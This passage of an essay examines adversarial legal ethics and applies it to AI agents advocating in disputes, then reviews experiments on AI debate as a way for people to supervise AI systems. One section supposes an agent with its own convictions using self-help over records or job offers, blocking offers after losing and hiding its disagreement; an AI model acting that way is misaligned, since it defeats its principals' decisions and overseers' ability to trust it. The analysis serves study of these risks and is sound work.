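Spaulding's main objection is practical. Luban writes in one place that the adversary system excuses only slight wrongs, and in another that only a serious moral obligation overrides a lawyer's duties. Letting the wrong side win a financial dispute could be too serious to excuse but not serious enough to override those duties. Clients would keep lawyers away from important decisions if lawyers betrayed them over modest wrongs. Betraying clients only to prevent grave harm would hardly change the lawyer's role, because American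 lawyers can already turn most clients away. Lawyers also rarely know all the facts, so they may misjudge the harm, though this doesn't apply to Williston, who had the letter.

### Simon, Applbaum and the replies

William Simon, a law professor, wants lawyers to do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the particular case. By justice he mostly means the legal merits, so he isn't asking lawyers to follow their private morality. He would have Williston consider how reliably the opposing lawyer and the court's procedures would bring out the truth, and take more responsibility for the result the less reliable they were. This is a sensible response to the inequality between lawyers described in the last section, but it relies on each lawyer to judge the merits of her own case. The research on role-induced bias suggests that she would tend to think justice favoured her client.

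Arthur Applbaum, a political philosopher, goes further and questions whether a role can create moral permissions at all. He gives the example of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, guillotined him after the Revolution, and then served the governments that followed. Sanson could have said that he was only doing his job, whoever was in power. If that doesn't excuse him, lawyers have to explain why the same defense excuses them. Applbaum argues that institutions ordinarily can't make an otherwise wrongful harm permissible. A misleading question is still misleading when it is called "cross-examination." A boxer may hit his opponent because they have both agreed to fight, but the shopkeeper never agreed to let a lawyer make her truthful evidence look doubtful.

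Hazard and Remus (2011), in *Advocacy Revalued*, reply that critics who accuse advocates of lying and cheating assume that someone has access to the ultimate truth. They draw on Aristotle's defence of rhetoric, in which people have to make public decisions without being certain of the facts. Advocates help a court construct a version of events that people can accept as authoritative. Hazard and Remus blame misconduct on how some lawyers practise rather than on the system's structure, and would address it through outside regulation. Their argument works best when the facts are uncertain, so it works less well for Williston, who knew that the judge was wrong.

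The legal scholar Bradley Wendel offers a reply that depends less on uncertainty about facts. He argues that the law gives people who disagree about what is right a provisional settlement so that they can live together, and that a lawyer who overrides it whenever her conscience objects defeats its purpose. That is a good reason for a lawyer to be cautious, but following it is hardest for people with strong convictions, who may think the settlement itself is unjust.

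Freedman defended the adversary system on grounds of individual rights, which gives it stronger support than the pragmatic case Luban allows. But he also held that American lawyers, who can usually choose their clients, should have to justify their choices, though once they accept a client they must represent him fully. In 1993 he publicly challenged Michael Tigar, a well-known trial lawyer, to explain why he was representing John Demjanjuk, whom the US government had accused of being a Nazi death-camp guard. Tigar defended his choice partly by pointing to evidence that government lawyers had withheld. A barrister bound by the cab-rank rule could have answered that she was required to take the case.

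### Lawyers with a cause

Cause lawyers take clients to advance their own convictions. The lawyers of the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, spent years preparing the challenge to racially segregated schools that won in the Supreme Court in 1954. Few of the families they represented could have paid for that work. Conviction can give a lawyer a reason to keep looking for evidence when the pay doesn't, as under Philadelphia's flat fees. Lawyers may also have other reasons, since the partisan law students searched hard even when their cases were weak.

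A believer may also understand a position better than someone who studies it only for a hearing. She knows which objections its supporters take seriously and which compromises they would accept. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, because a critic's summary will make them much less persuasive.

The same commitment can put a lawyer in conflict with her own client. In 1976 Derrick Bell, a law professor who had worked on school desegregation cases, argued that civil rights lawyers kept pressing for racially balanced schools after many black parents had come to care more about the quality of teaching. In Atlanta in 1973, the local NAACP branch accepted less integration in exchange for black leadership of the school system. The national organisation rejected the deal and suspended the branch's leaders.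 Its argument was serious, since a settlement would also bind future pupils and separate schools had long been worse, but the parents whose children were in those schools had to live with the result.

American professional rules give the client the final say on whether to settle, which should prevent the most obvious version of this conflict. They are less effective when a lawyer with much more experience than her client advises against an offer, or when she represents thousands of people who disagree.

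Conviction can also set an advocate against the court. In December 2020, Tim Crosland, a trained barrister who ran the climate charity Plan B, received an advance copy of a UK Supreme Court judgment against the charity over a third runway at Heathrow. He released the result a day early, breaking the court's embargo, to protest what he saw as a deeply immoral decision. The court fined him £5,000 for contempt. The judgment still took effect, but the court had trusted him to keep it confidential until its release. An institution that gives its advocates sensitive records or control over hiring would depend much more on such restraint.

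### Opposition by assignment

For about four centuries, the Catholic Church assigned an official to oppose candidates for sainthood. People called him the devil's advocate, though his title was promoter of the faith. He looked for weaknesses in the evidence about a candidate's virtues and reported miracles, and a lawyer for the candidate had to answer his objections. He didn't have to believe the candidate was unworthy, and as a Catholic he may well have hoped his objections would fail.

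In 1983 Pope John Paul II replaced the Church's partly adversarial canonization procedure with one closer to the inquisitorial model. He moved the main work from the promoter of the faith to the relator, who supervises a critical study of the candidate's life, including any unfavourable evidence. The promoter now mainly chairs the meeting of theologians who assess the study.

John Paul II canonised 482 people, far more than any earlier pope. The Church began to require fewer miracles and a shorter wait after death, and he wanted saints from more parts of the world, so the increase doesn't show that the devil's advocate had been keeping the numbers down. Three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and China, account for 340 of the 482, and nearly all of them had already been beatified, the stage before sainthood, under the old procedure. The increase also doesn't show that the Church made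 more mistakes, since nobody has an independent way to check.

Under the new procedure, the Church can still hear from sincere opponents. When it was considering Mother Teresa for sainthood, it interviewed the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a hostile book about her. She became a saint anyway, but Hitchens had his own reasons to look for damaging evidence, without being assigned to do so.

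*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position assigned to her, one known to disagree with it, and one whose real opinion was unknown. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of solutions people produced.

The devil's advocate who agreed with her assigned position was still less effective than someone who dissented without being asked, even though her listeners knew she believed what she was arguing. Perhaps they discounted what she said because she had been told to say it.

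Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes a related experiment in which each participant learned that two other people shared her preference for low compensation in a legal case. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked her to. The arguments were identical and written in advance, so the researchers could separate the speaker's sincerity from the quality of her arguments. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. In an earlier study of this kind, Nemeth's group found that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the view they already held.

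In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. If you answer a devil's advocate's objection well, she has no opinion to change, and you can't ask what would persuade her.

These results are evidence against assigning one member of a group to disagree, but they apply only loosely to courts. The participants were making up their own minds among people who mostly agreed with them, whereas a judge hears two opposing sides and expects both lawyers to be partisan. The researchers also measured participants' thoughts and solutions, and better results on these measures need not mean a more accurate verdict. The tavern-brawl experiment suggests that assigned opposition can still help a biased judge, even if sincere opposition would prompt more new ideas.

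Neither experiment included someone speaking for absent people who sincerely held the view. Lawyers often do this, and an AI agent would do it for the labour department in the hiring dispute. Listeners might treat such an agent as a role-player, or they might take its arguments seriously because they know real people believe them.

### Whose view an AI agent argues

An AI agent can argue for an ethical view because it represents a principal who holds that view, or because it holds the view itself. The two kinds of agent behave differently when the principal changes its mind, so we can tell them apart without settling whether AI systems have beliefs. Suppose the company in the hiring dispute decides that the labour department was right about its test. An agent that only represents the company would drop its objections and release the records. If the department then hired that agent, it would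 argue the department's side equally hard. An agent that holds the company's original view would keep looking for ways to preserve the test, and would argue the department's side badly or refuse to argue it.

The legal analogy fits the agent that only represents its principal. The principal's sincerity matters little, because many clients in ordinary courts are sincere too. The shopkeeper may be certain that the tenant's bath ruined her stock. Her lawyer doesn't have to share that certainty, and can tell her that the evidence is weak, relay a fair offer, or accept a ruling that she finds outrageous. Lawyers are valuable partly because they can deal with the court without sharing their clients' convictions.

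That distance takes some independence, which English barristers have a professional duty to maintain. In a Bar Council survey reported in Barrister Magazine's *Ethics culture remains strong at the Bar*, 51% of respondents said that pressure from clients to act unethically had caused problems, though only 27% of barristers replied, so the true share could be quite different. An AI agent trained mainly to do what its principal wants would face the same pressure without a career or a licence to protect. A duty of candour would mean little if the principal could instruct the agent to ignore it.

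An agent that holds the view itself is more like a cause lawyer, but it has fewer restraints. Crosland's protest ended with a fine, and a client can dismiss a lawyer who won't settle. An agent that controls records or job offers could resort to self-help, acting on its claim directly instead of submitting it for decision. It could keep blocking offers after losing the case, and if it was convinced that the ruling was unjust, it would have a reason to hide that.

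In practice, a model may be somewhere between the two. Training can leave it with moral leanings that its principal never asked for, and some experiments have found that models argue more persuasively for the view they already favour. Developers might therefore be tempted to match agents to causes. A matched agent would bring some of the effort and understanding of a cause lawyer, but it would also be more likely to resist when its principal wants to compromise.

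The proposal by Evans and colleagues runs into this difficulty because it puts government AI systems with built-in values into courtroom-style roles that anyone could fill. A system built to value equity is more like a lawyer who joined the case to win it for equity than an attorney who could take either side. If its department decided to settle for less, its role as attorney would require it to comply, but its values would give it a reason not to.

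Luban's and Applbaum's criticisms apply to either kind of agent, but different people may be to blame. If an AI agent isn't a moral agent, it can't be blamed for misleading the department, and the company that deployed it and the developer that trained it are responsible. They could say that the agent was only playing its part in an adversarial institution, but they would then need to show that the institution does enough good to excuse the harm, as Williston needed to when he left the letter on the table.

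## Whether a court's method can settle ethical disagreement

The company and the labour department in the hiring dispute disagree about what makes hiring fair, and no audit can settle that. Courts seldom face such a disagreement on its own. The two lawyers in the robbery case disagree about who emptied the till, but they accept the same definition of robbery, and the jury applies it whether or not the neighbour approves. If no such standard binds both sides, it is unclear what standard a judge would apply after hearing them.

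In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, Lon Fuller (1978) argues that judging a dispute requires a standard. He borrows an example from the logician Frege, in which an accusation needs an accuser, an accused, an act, somebody to hear it, and a principle that condemns the act. "Give me that!" can be a plea or a threat, but "I have a right to it" makes sense only if some principle could show the speaker to be right or wrong. If no principle of fair hiring binds both the company and the department, each can make demands, but neither can make a claim that a judge could test.

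### Hampshire's case for hearing the other side

The philosopher Stuart Hampshire thought that people could share a procedure even when they shared no idea of the good. His *Justice Is Conflict* (1996) starts from the claim that moral conflict never ends. People have different memories, languages, religions and loyalties, and many define their moral outlook by what they reject. Fundamentalists reject permissive societies, for instance, and liberals reject any authority that nobody may question. So Hampshire doesn't expect people ever to agree on substantive justice, such as the right distribution of wealth.

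A society divided over an ethical question still has to act, and it can settle what to do by force or by some recognised way of arguing. Hampshire finds that wherever societies argue, they have to hear the other side. This applies to courts that decide between moral claims, councils that debate war and peace, and inquiries into who was to blame for a riot or a famine. The more detailed rules are accidents of history, but he thinks a procedure that refuses to hear one side is unjust everywhere. Even a duel can be fair in this limited way, because its rules give both men the same chance, while an ambush has no rules.

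Hampshire needs a reason for people to accept fair procedure even when their idea of the good leaves no room for it. He argues that private thinking imitates public argument. A child watches adults contradict each other and reach decisions, and learns to do the same silently. In his view, everyone, including the fanatic, therefore weighs arguments for and against when deciding what to do. He concludes that the authority of fair procedure comes from the structure of practical reasoning, which the fanatic already uses.

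This is the weakest step in his argument. A crusader can carefully weigh two routes to an enemy city without giving its inhabitants a hearing. He can even rehearse their arguments to rebut them. Considering both sides of his own decision gives him no obvious reason to let people with other aims influence it. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* (the Latin means "hear the other side") asks how anyone could justify a fair hearing as the basis for dealing with conflicts of value.

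Hampshire's lectures also offer a better answer, which starts from evils that people recognise in every culture, including massacre, torture, starvation and tyranny. Abramovich (2019), in *Conflict or Avoiding Evil*, reads his defence of procedure as a negative one, based on avoiding such evils. Someone who despises liberal society still has reason to prefer an argument to a civil war. But that reason gets weaker as his chances of winning improve, so it won't restrain the stronger side much.

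People also disagree about what a fair procedure is. Hampshire accepts this, and says they have to argue and negotiate about procedure as they do about wealth. But sometimes they can't agree on who the sides are. In a dispute over animal farming, one group may think pigs have claims of their own and need an advocate. Farmers may reply that only people can be parties. Whether or not the court appoints an advocate for the pigs, it concedes a good part of one group's case. The rule that both sides deserve a hearing can't settle this, because somebody has to list the sides before applying it.

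Hampshire didn't claim that people should always accept the result of a procedure. He would obey a majority he disagreed with unless its policy was so evil and destructive that it overrode the claims of justice. People with strong ethical convictions are the most likely to think this exception applies to them. A person who believes that abortion kills a child, or that farms torture millions of animals, already believes that a policy allowing this is overwhelmingly evil. Hampshire called shared rationality a weak protection and described himself as a pessimist.

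His argument does give opponents who can't defeat each other a reason to listen. It doesn't particularly support using partisan advocates, since a German judge hears both sides too, and his own examples include parliaments and diplomatic negotiations. It also covers only the hearing, and a judge who has listened fairly to the company and the department still needs some basis for choosing between them.

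### Fuller's polycentric disputes

Even an agreed standard may not make a dispute suitable for a judge. Fuller thought that adjudication gives people a particular way to take part in a decision, by presenting evidence and reasoned argument to someone who has to listen. That participation becomes meaningless in disputes whose parts are so connected that settling one changes all the others. Fuller called these disputes polycentric, a term he took from Michael Polanyi.

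In one of his examples, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to the Metropolitan Museum and the National Gallery "in equal shares" without saying which museum should get which. If the Gallery gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more. A lawyer can't usefully argue for the Cézanne alone, because its value to the client depends on which other paintings the client gets. One museum's lawyer told the judge that the two museums were good friends and would work it out.

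Fuller makes the same point about a court that sets every wage and price. A rise in the price of aluminium would affect the demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood, and each of those changes would cause others. A four-cent rise might also affect different people from a three-cent rise, so the court couldn't say in advance whom it should hear. Picking a football team by adjudication would fail for a similar reason, because moving Jones to quarterback would change the best positions for the other players in different ways from moving him to left end.

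Fuller thought that such problems could be handled well only by a manager who decides everything together or by a bargain between the parties. But he thought that almost every case has some polycentric elements. Suppose a court rules that a railway was negligent for not building an underpass at the crossing where someone was hurt. If that crossing is like all the others, the railway may now have to build underpasses along the whole line, and blasting accidents could kill more people than the underpasses would save. The workers who might die in the blasting, unlike the injured person, have no lawyer in court.

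Ethical disputes can be bitter without being polycentric. People disagree deeply about whether a doctor may help a dying patient to end her life, but one patient's case has few parties and roughly two possible answers. A hospital's budget is polycentric even if its managers agree on every moral question. Allocating donor kidneys is both ethically disputed and polycentric. If an advocate persuades a judge that age shouldn't count against her client, the client moves up the queue and someone else moves down. Who moves down depends on how the hospital weighs waiting time, tissue match and expected benefit, and the person who loses the kidney was probably not at the hearing.

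The hiring dispute can be of either kind. An arbiter could decide whether the company may use its test at all. If the agents are arguing over how much weight to give the test, experience, interviews and local recruitment across fifty jobs, the problem is more like Mrs Timken's paintings. The agents would probably do better to bargain over all the weights together than to argue each one separately, and the arbiter could settle disputes about whether either side had kept the bargain.

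### Waldron's objection to judges

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to letting judges settle moral disagreements, even when the question is simple enough to put to them. In *Judges as moral reasoners* (2009), he replies to people who think judges handle questions of rights better than legislators do. One of them, Ronald Dworkin, argued that the US Supreme Court ensures that the country debates its most basic moral questions as matters of principle. Waldron grants that judges' opinions often read like good moral philosophy, because they define terms, separate issues and answer objections.

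But a judge also has to follow statutes and earlier decisions. A precedent can keep a judge from following a good moral argument to its conclusion, and judges can give a consideration extra weight simply because earlier judges relied on it. Waldron thinks that legal and moral reasoning are so thoroughly mixed in a judgment that one can't evaluate the moral part separately.

He illustrates this with abortion. The House of Commons' 1966 debate on a bill to reform abortion law fills about a hundred pages of the official record. Members of both main parties spoke on each side and discussed the moral questions directly. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) is about fifty pages long, but only a couple of paragraphs deal with the moral importance of reproductive rights. A few more deal with the status of the fetus, mostly to show that opinions differed. Much of the rest is history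 and case law.

Waldron doesn't blame the judges for this. Someone who decides in the name of a whole society has good reason to respect what that society has already decided. When a society needs a fresh decision, though, he prefers a legislature, where members argue all the main positions and then vote as equals. A vote also avoids Fuller's problem about standards. Fuller observed that people expect a judge to defend her decision rationally, but accept a majority's decision because it is the majority's.

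One good debate and one judgment are a small sample, and Waldron admits that real legislatures are often much less orderly than his ideal. *Constitutions as Living Trees* (2005), a reply to Waldron's earlier work, defends judicial review with a "common law" model in which the meaning of rights can develop case by case. In *Rights and moral reasoning*, Sadurski (2009) denies that spelling out constitutional rights takes any special moral capacity. If Sadurski is right, neither side can win the argument by showing that the officials it favours are better at moral reasoning.

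A more practical reply is that a judge must rule on a claim brought by someone with standing, whereas a legislature can ignore a small group for decades. Some decisions also can't wait for a parliament to debate them.

Waldron's objection applies more to judges than to opposed advocates, since the members of Parliament who argued about abortion in 1966 were advocates too. The objection would not apply to AI agents that argued in front of a legislature. An AI arbiter with no statutes or precedents to follow would avoid the legal distortions he describes, but it would be making new moral decisions for people who never elected it. If it followed settled rules, its decisions would have more authority, but it would often be applying someone else's answer to the moral question.

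### The conjoined twins

In September 2000 the English Court of Appeal had to decide within weeks whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins, killing one to save the other. The judges called the twins Jodie and Mary (*In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)*, 2001). Each had her own brain, heart and lungs, but Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and Jodie's heart pumped blood for both through a shared artery. Their doctors expected Jodie's heart to fail within about three to six months, which would kill both girls. If surgeons separated them, Mary would die within minutes and Jodie would probably have a fairly normal life.

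The parents were devout Roman Catholics and refused. They believed that both daughters had a right to life and that God's will should decide what happened to them. The hospital asked the High Court to declare the operation lawful, and Mr Justice Johnson did so on 25 August, when the twins were 17 days old. The parents appealed.

Each twin had her own legal team, led by Judith Parker for Jodie and David Harris for Mary. Harris was instructed by the Official Solicitor, a public official who represents people who can't conduct their own case. In *The court's role in life and death decisions*, Gates recalls from his time in that post that one commentator compared Mary's position to being on death row. The parents and the hospital also had lawyers, and another team assisted the judges without representing anybody. The Archbishop of Westminster and the Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, sent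 written arguments.

Simon Taylor, for the parents, argued that separation was in neither twin's interests and would be unlawful anyway, because it was a positive act that would end Mary's life. He recognised that he would struggle to show that Jodie was better off attached to her sister. The hospital's lawyer tried to defend Johnson's view that the surgeons would only be withdrawing Mary's blood supply, much as doctors may lawfully stop feeding a permanently unconscious patient through a tube. Parker argued that family judges often face children whose interests conflict, and then choose the least harmful option. The case for leaving Mary alone was easy to state, since the operation would kill her. Under questioning, the surgeon agreed that it had no therapeutic benefit for her if she was going to die.

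### Where the law ran out

Lord Justice Ward, who gave the leading judgment, insisted that "This court is a court of law, not of morals". He divided the case into legal questions: whether separation was in Jodie's interests, whether it was in Mary's, what the court should do if those interests conflicted, and whether the surgeons would be committing murder.

The Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the court's "paramount" consideration, which gave Ward little help with the conflict because a court can't put two children's welfare first. He relied on an earlier case about contact between a baby in care and his teenage mother, who was legally a child herself. The judges there had weighed the two children's interests against each other, so he did the same. This is the kind of reasoning Waldron has in mind, in which a judge relies partly on a case about visits to decide a question about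 killing one child to save another.

Ward said he was comparing what the operation would do for each twin, not what their lives were worth. But he soon turned to moral argument. He imagined Jodie protesting that her sister was killing her. He compared the parents to a family at the gates of a concentration camp who can save one child or lose both, and thought loving parents would save the stronger. An obvious objection is that the guards would kill the child left behind, whereas the surgeons would kill Mary.

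Ward held that, under criminal law, the surgeons would intend Mary's death because they knew it was virtually certain. He still thought the operation lawful, since they would be defending Jodie from a fatal threat, much as in self-defence. All three judges dismissed the appeal, but they disagreed about Mary's interests. Ward and Lord Justice Brooke thought the operation was against them, while Lord Justice Robert Walker thought it would serve them, because it would give her a body of her own and because her continued life offered her nothing except possible pain.

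### What the lawyers contributed

The lawyers improved the reasoning a good deal. Johnson had found that Mary's remaining months would be "worth nothing to her" and would hurt her. Drawing on counsel's criticisms, Ward showed that the evidence about pain was much less certain, and that a doctor had given the most alarming part after prompting from the judge. He also rejected the idea that Mary's life was worthless, and called it "utterly fanciful" to treat cutting into her body as an omission. He wrote that counsel's arguments had swayed him back and forth.

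But the Court of Appeal did much of the work that a purely passive judge would leave to the parties. Everyone in the lower court had assumed that Mary was legally a separate living person, and the appeal judges asked counsel to address whether she was. Brooke set the lawyers a reading list on the criminal law. The judges were uneasy that nobody had obtained a second medical opinion, so they encouraged a report from Great Ormond Street, a leading children's hospital in London, and all the parties agreed. Its doctors put Jodie's risk of death from the surgery and later complications at perhaps 1–2%, against the Manchester team's 5–6% for the operation. They also thought the twins might survive together for longer than the Manchester doctors had predicted, though not indefinitely.

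The parents decided not to appeal again. The Official Solicitor had permission to take Mary's case further, but dropped it after concluding that it had no prospect of success. In a second ruling, *In Re A (Minors) (Conjoined Twins)* (2000), the Court of Appeal refused to replace him with the director of a pressure group, however high its principles. The judges understandably preferred an advocate acting in an official role to one acting from conviction, because Mary was not a campaigner and her guardian had to exercise judgement on her behalf. But someone committed to the cause would probably have kept going, whereas the Official Solicitor ended the argument for Mary's life because he thought it would lose.

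### Facts, weak arguments, obedience and right answers

A hearing on an ethical dispute might settle the facts, expose weak arguments, produce a decision that the losing side obeys, or find the morally correct answer. The legal record supports some of these possibilities much better than others.

Ethical disputes often depend on facts, as the twins' case depended on how long Jodie's heart would last. Courts can settle such facts, but it's doubtful that partisanship makes them good at it. The parties in the twins' case agreed on most of the medicine, and the most useful new evidence came from a hospital the judges had brought in. The experiment with law students also gave reason to doubt the value of partisanship, although an opponent who has a clue to a hidden fact can still be useful.

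The evidence best supports using a court's method to expose weak arguments. An opponent doesn't need a complete moral theory, or one shared with the other side, to show that a moral argument is inconsistent or relies on a bad comparison. Johnson's claim that the operation was an omission failed in this way, as did part of the parents' case. They had said that they could not cope with Jodie's disabilities, but Ward pointed out that they seemed willing to have her separated if Mary died first, when the disabilities would be the same or worse. Experiments are needed to test whether AI advocates would expose such flaws as well as lawyers do.

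A position can still stand after a bad argument for it fails, though. Ward rejected most of Johnson's reasoning about Mary, but the court still upheld Johnson's decision. Some of the parents' reasons also turned out to be weak, but that did not defeat their main objection, that nobody may kill one daughter to save the other.

Courts get people to obey moral rulings they hate. The twins' parents told the court they understood that the law of England had to govern them, and they accepted their defeat. That fits the mock-trial findings on fairness, but the parents had little power to resist, because the hospital was caring for the twins and no longer needed their consent. Opponents of *Roe v. Wade* also largely worked within the law, but they campaigned against the ruling for almost fifty years, until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Hampshire would have considered that normal, since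 he thought people could respect a process and detest its result. Courts can also use police and prisons to enforce their rulings, so their record doesn't show how many losers would obey an institution that relied only on its fairness.

The record gives almost no reason to hope for a morally correct answer. If a jury wrongly convicts the neighbour, camera footage may turn up later and prove the mistake. No later discovery could show in the same way whether it was right to kill Mary. Surgeons separated the twins in November 2000, and Mary died and Jodie survived. This confirmed the doctors' predictions, but it did not confirm the judges' ethical views. In *Separating conjoined twins*, Wheeler (2019) doubts that surgeons could safely rely on the ruling today, and thinks they might have to persuade a jury that they had not committed murder.

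Courts have also reached terrible answers by following their rules. Waldron quotes an American judge who wrote in an 1837 dissent that he might admit the immorality of slavery "as a citizen and as a man", but that as a judge he had to apply the standard the law prescribed. Better advocates might have found him a legal way out, but they could not have made the standard just. Likewise, in the hiring dispute, an arbiter told to pick the best test scores and an arbiter told to protect disadvantaged applicants could hear the same two agents, reason without a mistake, and rule in opposite ways.

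## What happens when AI systems argue opposite sides

Courts provide evidence about human advocates and judges, but in the hiring dispute AI agents would do the arguing, and another AI system might give the ruling. Researchers have studied arrangements like this since 2018, mainly to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most of their experiments use questions with known answers, but a few use moral questions, where a good result is much harder to define.

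### How AI debate works

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human or AI judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). In one of their examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali system replies that an express service takes only two weeks. After a fixed number of turns, the person chooses a winner. During training, the winner gets a reward, so both systems become better at winning.

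Each reply narrows the dispute until the person only has to check something small, such as how long the express service takes, rather than compare everything about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. If an opponent can always expose a false claim, the best way to win is to tell the truth.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels, each arguing for a different digit, it was right 88.9% of the time. But the debaters could only reveal real pixels. Like the parties in Milgrom and Roberts's model, they could select evidence but not fake it, whereas a language model can make evidence up.

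Later experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for a single answer, like a trial where only one side's lawyer appears. The judge can often question the consultant. Researchers commonly assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one about half the time.

If debate beats consultancy, a judge does better with two partisan advisers than with one. That doesn't mean two partisans beat a neutral arbiter, because a consultant assigned to defend a falsehood isn't neutral and doesn't make the decision.

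### People judging disputed facts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject on which many people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims, such as that homemade masks block germs less well than surgical ones. After answering once, participants either heard two copies of the language model GPT-4o debate for three rounds or questioned one copy that argued for an assigned answer. The models could cite scientific sources. Participants then answered again.

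In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also get more specific questions about them wrong. About half the participants began with a false general belief like this. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each, and each participant judged only one case.

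| Experiment | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both experiments favour debate, but Carro and colleagues' 16-point improvement is less impressive than it looks. Their debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so people who were only guessing would tend to score higher the second time. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

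Other results from the same experiment make it more likely that the benefit is real. Another set of participants judged debates before discussing them in small groups. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63%, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Across both sets, about 61% of answers after debate were right, rising to 75% among those given with at least 85% confidence. Combining several people's judgments in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

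In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate's advantage over consultancy came mostly from people with mainstream views. Consultancy reduced their accuracy from 63% to 56%, while debate raised it from 64% to 71%. Sceptics improved with both methods, and the difference between their final scores under the two could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues also report how people did when the consultant was right and when it was wrong, which allows a rough estimate of how a neutral adviser might do. In their combined figures, people answered correctly about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, compared with 70% for debate.

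Suppose a single adviser worked out which answer the evidence supported and then argued for it. If people reacted to it as they did to the consultants, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would make them about as accurate as debate did, since 0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 37% is about 70%. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would raise their accuracy to about 79%. A good model with access to scientific sources might well be right that often.

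People might react differently to an adviser they believed was neutral. The calculation also assumes that the adviser tries to find the truth, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate because they did not want to rely on that assumption. Still, consultancy did badly largely because the researchers made the consultant argue for falsehoods half the time.

Debate has often helped most when the debaters knew something the judge did not. In experiments that Akbir Khan and colleagues published in 2024, AI systems argued about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debates.

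### AI systems as judges

If AI agents brought thousands of disputes a day, people could not judge them all, so an AI system would probably have to decide many. Carro and colleagues tested several AI judges on their science questions. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be chance.

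The AI judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed some judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% for true beliefs and falling from 13% to 8% for false ones. This resembles the early judgement that worried Fuller and Randall, and an opposing advocate did not prevent it. However, the researchers had told the model to keep to its assigned perspective unless given strong reasons to change, so the shift may partly reflect that instruction.

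Adding more judges did not reliably help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Panels of seven judges with different personas, drawn from several models, improved from 58% to 64% when they deliberated. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy acted as critic. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognised both right and wrong solutions. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made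 no significant difference for the other two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge worked through the critic's objections itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic had said. Having a critic seems to have made one judge, gpt-oss-20B, less careful. It had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

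The critic could agree with the proposer, so it was closer to an independent reviewer than to an advocate. Almost all of the benefit came from its opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for getting a second opinion from a capable reviewer, but not for requiring that reviewer to argue one side.

Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, come closer to comparing a court with a neutral arbiter. They tested GPT-5-mini on 1,250 yes-or-no questions, 250 each from law school exams, the Japanese bar exam, US tax law, privacy policies and a logic test. In one arrangement, the model answered alone. In another, a "plaintiff" model argued for yes, a "defendant" argued for no, the plaintiff replied, and a "judge" decided.

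The courtroom called the model four times per question, compared with once for the single model, but it did not score significantly higher. Their average scores were within 1.5 points of each other. The two arrangements disagreed on at most about a tenth of the questions, and the courtroom was right in 47% of those cases. Each question had only two possible answers, so the single model must have been right in the other 53%.

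The courtroom model did better than the single model on some ambiguous texts. One privacy policy covered "geolocation data", and the question was whether that included a user's WiFi location. The single model answered no because the policy did not mention WiFi. The courtroom model considered both readings and correctly answered yes. But across all the questions, its mistakes outweighed successes like this one.

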